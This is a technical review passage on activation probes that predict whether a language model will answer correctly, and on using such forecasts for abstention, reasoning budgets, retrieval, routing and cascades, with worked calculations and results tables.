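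On the full test sets, the gap between a model's own probe and the best external one was small or absent. Gemma's own probe beat the best external one by about 0.02 on each factual dataset, but Gemma's activations were usually also the best external source for predicting whether the other models would answer correctly. Its advantage therefore seems to come from activations that are more informative in general. Llama and Qwen had no such advantage, and none of the models had one on maths.

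Ashuach and colleagues tested the disagreement subsets with probes trained on all questions. Retraining on disagreements would have made the test meaningless. In those subsets, the target model is right exactly when the other model is wrong, so a retrained probe could reverse the other model's signal and appear to detect something about the target.

With the original three models, the target's own probe did better in all nine factual comparisons, always by a statistically significant margin. The table shows a later version that adds the larger Qwen3-32B as both a target and an external source. Each cell gives the difference in AUROC averaged over layers, then the difference at the best layer.

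| Target model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.023 / 0.056 | 0.034 / 0.081 | 0.025 / 0.035 | −0.010 / 0.005 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.032 / 0.065 | 0.018 / 0.030 | 0.020 / 0.042 | −0.011 / −0.007 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.016 / 0.033 | 0.015 / 0.039 | 0.015 / 0.031 | −0.004 / 0.011 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.000 / 0.005 | 0.022 / 0.012 | 0.015 / 0.045 | −0.009 / 0.001 |

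Nine of the twelve factual differences are significant by either measure. Most of the layer-averaged differences are between 0.015 and 0.034. Differences are usually larger at the best layer, partly because the average includes early layers, where the difference is near zero. The difference becomes reliably positive about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the model and grows from there. Small neural networks gave similar results to linear probes.

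Ashuach and colleagues summarise the factual gap as about 5%, which is easy to misread as 0.05 of AUROC. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the target's own probe closes:

*share of gap closed = (own AUROC − external AUROC) / (1 − external AUROC)*

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the difference is 0.034 and the share is 6.8%. Dividing one by the other gives 0.50 as the distance between the external probe and a perfect score. The external probe's AUROC on these disagreements was therefore about 0.50, and that of Gemma's own probe about 0.53. The same calculation gives approximate AUROCs for HotpotQA:

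| Target model | All questions: own probe | All questions: best external | Disagreements: own probe | Disagreements: best external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

A model's own probe thus predicts correctness well on ordinary questions but little better than chance on questions where models disagree. Most of the information it uses must therefore also predict the other models' results. Ashuach and colleagues expected lower scores on these questions, since models tend to disagree near the limit of what they know. At the best layer, the own probes do somewhat better on them, with AUROCs of roughly 0.53 to 0.61 across the factual datasets.

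On maths, the target's own probe had no consistent advantage, although the probes' scores were not all near chance. On the MATH problems where the models disagreed, the AUROC of the target's own probe, averaged across layers, comes to about 0.66 for Gemma and 0.38 for Llama. A shared scale of difficulty could produce both figures if Gemma tended to solve the easier of these problems and Llama the harder ones. When exactly one of two models solves each problem, a score with an AUROC of 0.66 for one model's successes has an AUROC of 0.34 for the other's.

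External probes did clearly better on GSM1K, scoring 0.09 to 0.145 higher at the best layer for the three smaller models. But those subsets contain only about 140 to 220 problems, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Ashuach and colleagues suggest that models differ in which facts they have memorised, while the difficulty of a maths problem lies in its structure, which any model can detect. This would also help explain why Lugoloobi and colleagues' earlier probes found human difficulty and a model's success rate encoded differently, because a problem can be hard for language models in general without being hard for students.

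To test which parts of a question the probes use, Ashuach and colleagues also reduced each question to its names and nouns, listed after a phrase such as "This text discusses", and trained new probes on the target model's activations. The new probes kept 54% of the original probes' advantage over chance on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA and 74% on HotpotQA. They kept 76% on MATH, probably because words such as "eigenvalue" reveal the topic. On GSM1K they fell to chance, since a phrase such as "savings account" doesn't indicate how many steps a problem takes.

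Much of the signal on factual questions therefore seems to be the model's familiarity with the things mentioned, which fits Cheang and colleagues' work on confident errors about well-known people. Familiarity can vary between models, because two models may have been trained on different amounts of text about the same footballer. But familiarity doesn't show whether the model has learned the particular fact needed to answer.

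### Does the test handicap the external probe?

Choosing questions by their outcome can create a gap even if the target's activations contain no information about whether it will answer correctly. In the example with 100 questions, suppose A's activations contain no such information, so A's own probe gives every question the same score, while B's activations perfectly predict which questions B will get right.

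| Probe for A's success | AUROC, all 100 questions | AUROC, the 20 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Reads A's activations | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reads B's activations | 0.8 | 0 |

B's signal helps across all the questions because A usually succeeds where B does, but it is always wrong on questions where the two models disagree. A's own probe then scores 0.5 higher on those questions, even without any information about A. Real activations contain much less information than this, but the real gap is also much smaller, so a mild version of this effect could explain a good part of it.

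In some of the factual results, the model's own probe scores higher than the external probe but is only at about chance. In the HotpotQA table, Gemma's own probe is at chance on the disagreements, and the external probe is slightly below chance. For Llama on TriviaQA, the corresponding figures work out to about 0.50 and 0.49.

Ashuach and colleagues respond to a related objection, that disputed questions are unusually hard and the added difficulty might favour a model's own probe. They argue that harder questions should hurt both probes equally, whereas the external probes deteriorated substantially and the own probes kept an advantage. This doesn't answer the objection about selection, because selection would produce the same pattern. The contrast is also weaker than their wording suggests. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the own probe fell by about 0.21 and the external probe by about 0.23.

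The lack of a gap on maths, where the same selection was used, doesn't rule out selection as the cause of the factual gap. Selection can mislead an external probe only if the other model's activations contain a signal specific to that model's own success. There would be no such signal if success on maths depends on difficulty that can be detected from any model's activations. The growth of the factual gap in later layers doesn't rule out selection either, because a misleading signal from the other model would grow there too.

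However, the objection works only if some model has private information about its own success. In the example, A's probe does better only because B's activations reveal B's results and A's do not. The objection therefore casts more doubt on the size of the gap and on which models have this information than on whether any model has it.

The best-layer results are the stronger evidence that the target models have it too. A handicap for the external probe can't explain why the target's own probe scores above 0.5, because it can lower only the external probe's score. Topic could still explain scores of 0.53 to 0.61, for example if one model is better at questions about sport and the other at questions about geography. Testing a text-only predictor on the same disagreements would show whether topic explains these scores.

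Ashuach and colleagues could run two fairer comparisons with the data they already have. First, they could use the embedding model's external probe to predict Llama's results on the questions where Llama and Qwen disagree. The embedding model doesn't answer questions, so it has no successes that could mislead the probe. Alternatively, they could keep all the questions, which avoids selecting them by outcome, and train two probes to predict A's success, one on B's activations and the other on A's and B's together. If the

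second probe predicted better, A's activations would contain something that the first could not get from B's.

### Changing what one model knows

A more direct test changes what a model knows while keeping the questions the same. Researchers could write several hundred facts about invented people and make two copies of one model. For each copy, they would toss a coin for each fact to decide whether to include it in further training. The training text would mention all the people equally often, so that every name became equally familiar. Both copies would then answer the same questions.

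Chance decides which facts a copy learns in this test, so a text-only predictor should have an AUROC of 0.5. An external probe on the other copy should also have an AUROC of 0.5, because separate coin tosses decide that copy's facts. An own-activation probe, trained beforehand on other questions, could beat 0.5 only by detecting what its copy had learned.

Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned LLaMA2 7B on one subject at a time, updating less than 0.5% of its parameters, and found that their unchanged probe's scores rose along with the model's accuracy. The subjects' names stayed the same, so a text-only predictor would have given the same scores before and after fine-tuning. The rise must come from a change in the model.

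This is good evidence that a probe, at least one that reads names, detects more than question difficulty. But the paragraphs also made the names more familiar, and the probe may have detected that instead of the new facts. Training a second copy on text that repeats a name without giving the tested facts would distinguish these two explanations. The probe also missed the fall in accuracy on other subjects.

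Later work finds that models' judgements about what they know often fail to keep up with changes in their knowledge. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning seven models on facts raised accuracy in all of them. But the AUROC of their judgements about whether they knew an answer fell in six, most of all in Qwen2.5-3B. Further training on judging their own knowledge restored these judgements and kept most of the gain in accuracy. The fall in AUROC could partly reflect a different mix of failures, since the models may have learned to answer some of the questions that were easiest to flag. Comparing judgements on only the newly learned facts, before and after training, would avoid this.

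*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) tests whether a confidence estimator follows changes in a model's knowledge during training. It uses "knowledge contrast sets", which highlight facts whose status changes between versions of the model. Training an estimator on several versions helped, but left substantial room for improvement. One possible reason is that each version has many confidence cues that work only for that version, and an estimator may learn those instead of cues that persist. If so, a probe could read real information about one version of a model and still become unreliable after an update.

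Establishing what a model knows is also hard. *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model* (2026) points out that a wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact is missing from the model's parameters. Controlled fine-tuning avoids part of this problem because the researchers know which facts they added. They still have to check that the model can recall those facts, since the format of the training examples affects how well it recalls them.

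## Acting on the forecast before anything is generated

For deciding whether a model should answer, a forecast that reflects only the question's difficulty is as useful as one that reflects the model's own knowledge, as long as the probabilities are accurate. The decision also depends on how much a right answer is worth, how much harm a wrong one does, and the other options for handling the question.

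### When to decline

Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs *c*, and declining is worth 0. If the answer will be right with probability *p*, the expected value of answering is:

*p × 1 − (1 − p) × c = p(1 + c) − c*

Answering has a positive expected value when *p*, the predicted probability that the answer will be correct, is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*), where *c* is the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. If the harm and benefit are equal, *c* is 1 and the model should answer whenever *p* is above 0.5. The threshold is 0.75 for *c* = 3 and 0.9 for *c* = 9.

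Suppose a model would answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. A probe flags 240 of the 400 questions the model would get wrong and mistakenly flags 120 of the 600 it would get right. If the model declines the flagged questions, coverage falls to 64%, accuracy on answered questions rises from 60% to 75%, and the system avoids 36% of the generations.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Total value, *c* = 3 |
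|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 600 | 400 | 60% | −600 |
| Decline 360 at random | 384 | 256 | 60% | −384 |
| Decline the 360 flagged questions | 480 | 160 | 75% | 0 |
| Answer nothing | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

This probe is about as good as many real ones. If it gave only two scores, "flagged" and "not flagged", its AUROC would be 0.70.

The total value rises from −600 to 0, the same as answering nothing, because the model gets 75% of the remaining questions right, which is exactly the break-even point for *c* = 3. If the scores also vary among those questions, a stricter threshold could bring the total above 0. With *c* = 1, the same probe raises the total from 200 to 320. If *c* is below 0.5, the probe lowers the total, because the model would have answered a third of the flagged questions correctly.

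Declining may also be worth something, for example if a person then answers the question. If declining is worth *r*, the model should answer when *p* is greater than (*c* + *r*)/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 3 and *r* = 0.2, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.8.

### Reasoning longer on some questions

A reasoning model could also spend more tokens on a question instead of declining it. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkSwitcher*, use a forecast to choose between short and long reasoning. They get short reasoning from models trained to reason at length by inserting an empty reasoning block after the question. For each training problem, they sample answers in both modes and measure the two success rates. A small network then learns to predict both rates from the model's representation of the question. The system uses long reasoning if:

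*predicted success with long reasoning − predicted success with short reasoning ≥ τ*

Suppose τ is 0.2. A problem with predicted success rates of 0.90 (short) and 0.95 (long) gets short reasoning, and one with 0.20 and 0.70 gets long reasoning. A problem with 0.05 and 0.10 also gets short reasoning, because the model will probably fail either way. A rule based only on difficulty would use the most tokens on that last problem.

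The table shows averages over seven collections of maths problems for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Always short | 46.0% | 1,079 |
| Always long | 64.6% | 7,617 |
| Switch using a text classifier | 60.7% | 6,021 |
| ThinkSwitcher | 62.8% | 5,405 |

ThinkSwitcher uses 29% fewer tokens than long reasoning and loses 1.8 points of accuracy. Choosing at random between long and short reasoning, with the same total token use, would give an accuracy of about 58%, so the forecast adds four or five points. The forecast helps to separate questions within a collection, as well as easy collections from hard ones. The same calculation within each collection gives a gain of less than one point on GSM8K and MATH, but about four to eight points on the five competition sets.

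In *DiffAdapt*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) use three strategies, each with its own prompt, temperature and token limit. Problems predicted to be easy get 40% of the full token limit, normal ones get all of it, and hard ones get half. They call the strategy for hard problems "fail fast", since the model will probably fail on these problems however long it reasons.

Liu and colleagues label each training problem by sampling ten answers and combining the success rate with the model's average uncertainty about its next token. They train a small network to predict this label from the last layer's activation after the prompt. Choosing a strategy based on the prediction, rather than always using the normal one, reduced token use by 22.4% for Qwen3-4B and by about 10% for two other models, with similar or better accuracy. On 40 olympiad problems, it also cut the running time from 64 minutes to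 10, far more than a 22% saving in tokens would suggest. The problems ran in batches of ten, where one very long answer can delay the rest, so the gain may be much smaller on other workloads.

Liu and colleagues estimate that perfectly choosing among the three strategies for each question would raise accuracy by 7.2% over the best single strategy. This overstates what a forecast could achieve, because they choose the strategy after seeing which answers are right. Part of the gain comes from having three attempts. A model with a 50% chance of being right on each of three independent attempts would get at least one right 87.5% of the time.

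### Retrieving documents or altering the activations

A low forecast doesn't show whether retrieving documents would help. An encyclopaedia article would probably fix Mistral 7B's error about A. A. Milne's birth year, but not a mistake in arithmetic. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026) therefore describes a predictor that estimates how much retrieval will improve the answer. The model processes the question twice, once alone and once with five retrieved passages, and the predictor uses the final activations from both runs. The predictor isn't strictly a probe, because training also adds small adapters that change the model's activations.

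The method needs no output tokens, but it can run only after the search. It can therefore keep unhelpful passages out of the prompt, but it doesn't save the work of finding them. To avoid the search, a predictor would have to use the question alone to forecast the model's success with and without retrieval, much as ThinkSwitcher does for short and long reasoning.

In *FactCheckmate*, Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues (2024) try to correct the model's activations before it answers. A classifier uses the question's activations to predict whether the answer will be right. Its accuracy on Natural Questions is roughly 70% to 79%, compared with 50% for guessing. If the predicted probability of a right answer is 0.3 or lower, a second network computes a vector from the last prompt token's activation and adds it to that activation. This vector differs between questions, unlike the fixed steering directions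 that Lavi and colleagues used to increase abstention.

Alnuhait and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare answers with and without the change. With the simpler version of the second network, the altered answers won at least 60% of the comparisons for every model, and the average win rate was 34.4 points higher with the change than without it. The researchers describe the altered answers as 34.4% more factual, but a win rate doesn't show how many wrong answers became right. In their example, the correct answer is "May 2024", and the change turns "2025" into "May". GPT-4o can rate "May" as better, although both answers are wrong. The researchers rejected exact matching because it misses such partial improvements, but including exact-match results as well would have shown how often the change fully corrects an answer.

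The second network also learned from activations at the end of complete answers, with the model's activations after the correct answer as its targets. In use, however, it changes an activation from before the answer starts, and it is unclear why the same correction should work there. Roy and colleagues corrected no errors with a fixed direction, though that result has its own problems. The two networks together increase running time by only about 1.2%, so even a small real improvement would be useful.

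### Choosing which model answers

Routing sends each question to one of several models. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested it with five options: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a DeepSeek reasoning model, and GPT-OSS-20B at its low, medium and high reasoning settings. A separate probe for each option forecasts whether the majority vote of five answers will be correct. The router picks the option with the highest value of:

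*predicted probability of success − λ × cost*

Cost is the option's average price on the training problems, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much accuracy the user would give up to save money. Suppose a cheap model has a forecast of 0.8 and a cost of 0.1, while an expensive one has a forecast of 0.9 and a cost of 1. With λ = 0.2, the scores are 0.78 and 0.70, so the cheap model answers. With λ = 0, cost doesn't affect the scores, so the expensive model answers.

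The table shows results on the 5,000 MATH test problems. Costs are based on a commercial provider's prices, and the router's costs include processing the prompt with every candidate model.

| Choice of model | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82.7% | $3.28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B low | 86.6% | $4.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B medium | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| GPT-OSS-20B high | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Router, λ = 0.1 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
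| Router, λ = 0 | 93.1% | $26.18 |
| Perfect choice | 95.7% | $6.44 |

With λ = 0.1, the router matches the accuracy of the high setting at about 70% lower cost. But most of this saving doesn't require a forecast, because using the medium setting for every problem costs 71% less than using the high one and lowers accuracy by only 0.6 points. The router with λ = 0 is better evidence that the probes help, because it is more accurate than any single model and costs about a third less than the high setting. A router that always chose perfectly would be even more accurate and cost far less, so the forecasts miss much of the possible gain.

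On AIME 2025, the router matched the high setting's accuracy of 93.3% and cost $1.15 instead of $1.75. That is a saving of 34%, although Lugoloobi and colleagues report 37%. The test has only 30 problems, so each one changes accuracy by 3.3 points. The result may depend more on the forecasts' average levels than on how well they rank problems. The linear probe for the high setting ranked these problems worse than chance, but a router can still do well if the forecasts for the stronger settings are higher overall.

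GSM8K left little to gain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone answers 94.5% of the problems correctly for $0.43, and the router needed $0.47 to match it.

Processing a short maths problem with every candidate model takes little compute, but longer prompts take more, and every candidate has to be available. An external probe could avoid this by forecasting all the models' results from one model's activations. But the external probes that Ashuach and colleagues tested did badly on questions that only one of two models gets right, and these questions matter most when routing between models of similar strength.

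*IntroLM* (Hosseini Kasnavieh, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) routes prompts between a small model and a large one using only the small model's activations. The method adds special tokens after the prompt and trains adapters that affect only those tokens. The added tokens can attend to the whole prompt, but the answer's tokens cannot attend to them, so the model's answers stay the same. A classifier uses the added tokens' activations to forecast whether the small model will succeed.

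The table shows AUROCs for Qwen3-8B. The text classifier is DeBERTa, an encoder with 435 million parameters. General questions combine MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GSM8K.

| Predictor | General questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 0.758 | 0.718 |
| Classifier on the last prompt token | 0.871 | 0.810 |
| IntroLM | 0.891 | 0.863 |

The added tokens improve AUROC by 0.02 on general questions and 0.05 on HotpotQA, so the ordinary last-token activation provides most of the advantage over the text classifier. Part of that advantage on HotpotQA may come from prompt length, because prompts there average about 1,500 tokens and encoders of this kind typically handle only 512.

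Compared with a router based on a text classifier, IntroLM sent 30% fewer general questions and 41% fewer HotpotQA questions to Qwen3-32B on average, at the same measured reliability. The average time savings were smaller, at 15% and 18%, because the small model has to process every prompt first. The reliability measure counts only the small model's wrong answers as errors, as if the large model were always right. Actual accuracy would therefore be lower, and sending a question to the large model would sometimes bring no benefit.

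### Combining early and late forecasts

A system can make a rough decision from the prompt and check it once an answer exists. Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HARISSA*, designed such a policy for organisations that can't send their data to a cloud model, such as some hospitals. It tries the available ways of answering in order of cost:

1. Before each option except the last, forecast its success from the last prompt token's activation. If the probability is below a skip threshold, move to the next option without generating anything.
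2. Otherwise, generate an answer and estimate from the activation at its last token whether it is right. Stop if this probability reaches a second threshold. If it doesn't, discard the answer and move on.
3. If no earlier answer passes, generate one with the last option.
4. Give the user the final answer if its probability is high enough, and otherwise pass the question to a person.

Alkiek and colleagues choose the thresholds to minimise the average of:

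*wrong answer delivered + λ × seconds taken + μ × question passed to a person*

The first and last terms are 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, so λ and μ are the numbers of wrong answers that one second and one referral count as, respectively. Alkiek and colleagues first fine-tune the model to make its activations more informative about correctness, then use logistic regression for both forecasts. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC of the forecast made after the answer by 0.06 to 0.12, and that of the forecast made before it by at most 0.04.

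They tested the policy on two sets of medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA, and on the multiple-choice part of BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks. In the first setting, a single device runs Qwen 3.5 4B, which can answer directly or reason first. The table shows the average AUROC for these two options.

| Information available | MedQA | MedMCQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question text | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
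| Activation at the last prompt token | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Activation at the end of the answer | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.92 |

The question's text predicts success reasonably well on BBH, where some tasks are visibly harder than others, and hardly at all on the medical exams. Adding the activations improves the prediction on all three sets, but on the medical questions, seeing the answer improves it more.

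On the device, tuning set the skip threshold to 0 for all three sets, so the policy always generated a direct answer first and the early forecast had no effect. The latencies help explain this. On MedQA, a direct answer takes 9.8 seconds and a reasoned one takes 81. If the direct answer passes the check with probability *a*, trying it first takes 9.8 + (1 − *a*) × 81 seconds on average. That is faster than going straight to reasoning unless *a* is below 9.8/81, or about 12%, and an early forecast with an AUROC of 0.63 can rarely identify such a question. Reasoning is also more accurate, so skipping the direct answer can still be worthwhile if accuracy matters enough. For MedQA, tuning used the skip only when Alkiek and colleagues valued one percentage point of accuracy at 30 seconds instead of 10.

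The table compares the full policy with a version that decides from the prompt alone.

| Questions | Always direct | Always reason | Decide from the prompt | HARISSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 78.8%, 9.8 s | 86.2%, 81.0 s | 85.2%, 55.1 s | 85.7%, 33.0 s |
| MedMCQA | 63.6%, 7.8 s | 68.6%, 66.4 s | 66.2%, 27.0 s | 68.5%, 38.4 s |
| BBH | 82.2%, 5.7 s | 90.6%, 44.9 s | 86.5%, 15.0 s | 88.7%, 11.7 s |

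Deciding from the prompt was less accurate on all three sets and slower on two. It was still more accurate than reasoning on randomly chosen questions, but only by about one to two points. For the same average time, random choice would give about 83.5% on MedQA, 65.2% on MedMCQA and 84.2% on BBH.

Tuning seems somewhat noisy, judging by the paper's figures. With a skip threshold of 0, removing the skip should change nothing, but on MedQA the version without it scored 86.6% in 39.7 seconds, compared with 85.7% in 33.0 seconds for the version with it.

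The early skip was useful on a server with four sizes of Qwen 3.5. The smallest model takes 5.8 seconds per MedQA question, and the next smallest takes 9.8. If the second model's answer would pass, trying the smallest first saves time only if its answer has at least a 59% chance of passing (5.8/9.8), but the smallest model answers only 46% of the questions correctly. After tuning, the policy skipped it on most questions. Without the skip, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 75.5%, and the average time rose from 11.6 to 13.3 seconds.

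Alkiek and colleagues also compare HARISSA with two earlier systems that always try the smallest model first. HARISSA was about 12 points more accurate on MedQA in nearly the same time. But always using the 4-billion-parameter model gives 78.8% in 9.8 seconds, so most of the 12 points come from avoiding the smallest model, and doing that requires no forecast. At their exchange rate of half a second per point of accuracy, that fixed choice is slightly better than HARISSA on MedQA and clearly better on MedMCQA. HARISSA is worth the extra time only on BBH, where it scores 91.3% in 8.1 seconds, compared with 82.8% in 5.7 seconds for the 4-billion-parameter model.

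Referral to a person uses the activation at the end of the answer, so the model has to generate the answer first. On the device, the policy referred 8.7% of MedQA questions, which lowered the share of wrong answers delivered from 14.3% to 9.7%. Alkiek and colleagues compare it with three signals that also need a finished answer, so the comparison doesn't show how well referral would work from the prompt alone.

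Davidov and colleagues, whose rule checks the forecast at every token, measured how much of the saving remains when a system waits instead of deciding from the prompt. When the rule declined 10% of problems, it saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as deciding from the prompt would have. When it declined 90%, it saved 92% to 95% as many. On GSM8K, where the two models solve 87% and 88% of the problems, declining 10% raised accuracy on the rest to 92%. Among the methods that decide before the model answers, a probe did best. Asking the model whether it could answer correctly, or fine-tuning it to abstain, often did no better than answering everything.

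### When a threshold stops working

A threshold that works on one set of questions can fail on another, even if the probe ranks the questions within each set equally well. The table uses the 1,000-question example from the start of the section and changes one thing at a time. In the second column, the questions are harder, but the probe still flags 60% of errors and 20% of successes. In the third, the model does as well as on the original questions, but the probe's scores are higher on the new ones, so it flags only 30% of errors and 10% of successes.

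| | Original questions | Harder questions | Higher scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy on all questions | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Share flagged | 36% | 44% | 18% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 75% | 57% | 66% |
| Total value, *c* = 3 | 0 | −400 | −300 |

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tests thresholds on a model's estimate of whether its answer is true. With a threshold calibrated on TriviaQA, models answered too often on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure entities. With a threshold calibrated on PopQA, they were too cautious on TriviaQA. In both cases the ranking stayed the same and only the threshold was wrong, much as when Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues applied their trivia threshold to questions about cities.

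Formal guarantees that assume new questions resemble the old ones can fail when the questions change. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tests abstention rules that should keep the error rate on accepted cases below 10%. Each rule was tested 27 times, with three training runs in each of nine changed environments. Two rules on two models exceeded the limit in three to six of the 27 tests, even though their average error rates were only about 5% to 6%. A low average can therefore hide a group of questions on which the threshold has failed.

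The share of questions that the probe flags is the easiest thing to monitor, because it needs no grading. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) set a probe for memorised text to flag 10% of positions in ordinary text. The probe flagged 10% of positions in new text of the same kind, but 3.8% in answers full of numbers and 12.7% in chat instructions. A change like this shows that the scores have moved, but not why. In the third column of the table above, the share flagged halves, as it might if the questions had become easier, but accuracy on answered questions falls.

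Grading a sample of the answers shows the difference. With 200 graded answers, the standard error is about 3 points, so a fall from 75% to 57% would be obvious and a fall to 66% would probably show. Sampling each type of question separately would help find failures that affect only one type. The system should also answer a small random share of the flagged questions and have those answers graded but not shown to users, because otherwise nobody can tell how many flagged questions it would have answered correctly.

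A threshold can be quite stable when the questions stay similar. Davidov and colleagues set theirs to decline a chosen share of problems, and on new problems from the same collection, the share declined differed from the chosen one by less than 1.2 percentage points on average. Setting a threshold this way requires only a good ranking. If the threshold is based on the penalty for an error, as in the rule *c*/(1 + *c*), the probabilities also have to be calibrated, and a change in the questions can ruin the calibration without affecting the ranking.

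Replacing the model is riskier than changing the questions, because the new model produces different activations for the same prompt. Alnuhait and colleagues found that a classifier trained on the activations of three models worked poorly on other models. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* suggests that even an update to the same model can make old confidence cues unreliable. The safest response is to run a stored set of questions through the new model, grade its answers, and refit the probe and threshold. Otherwise, the old probe may keep flagging questions that the new model would answer correctly.
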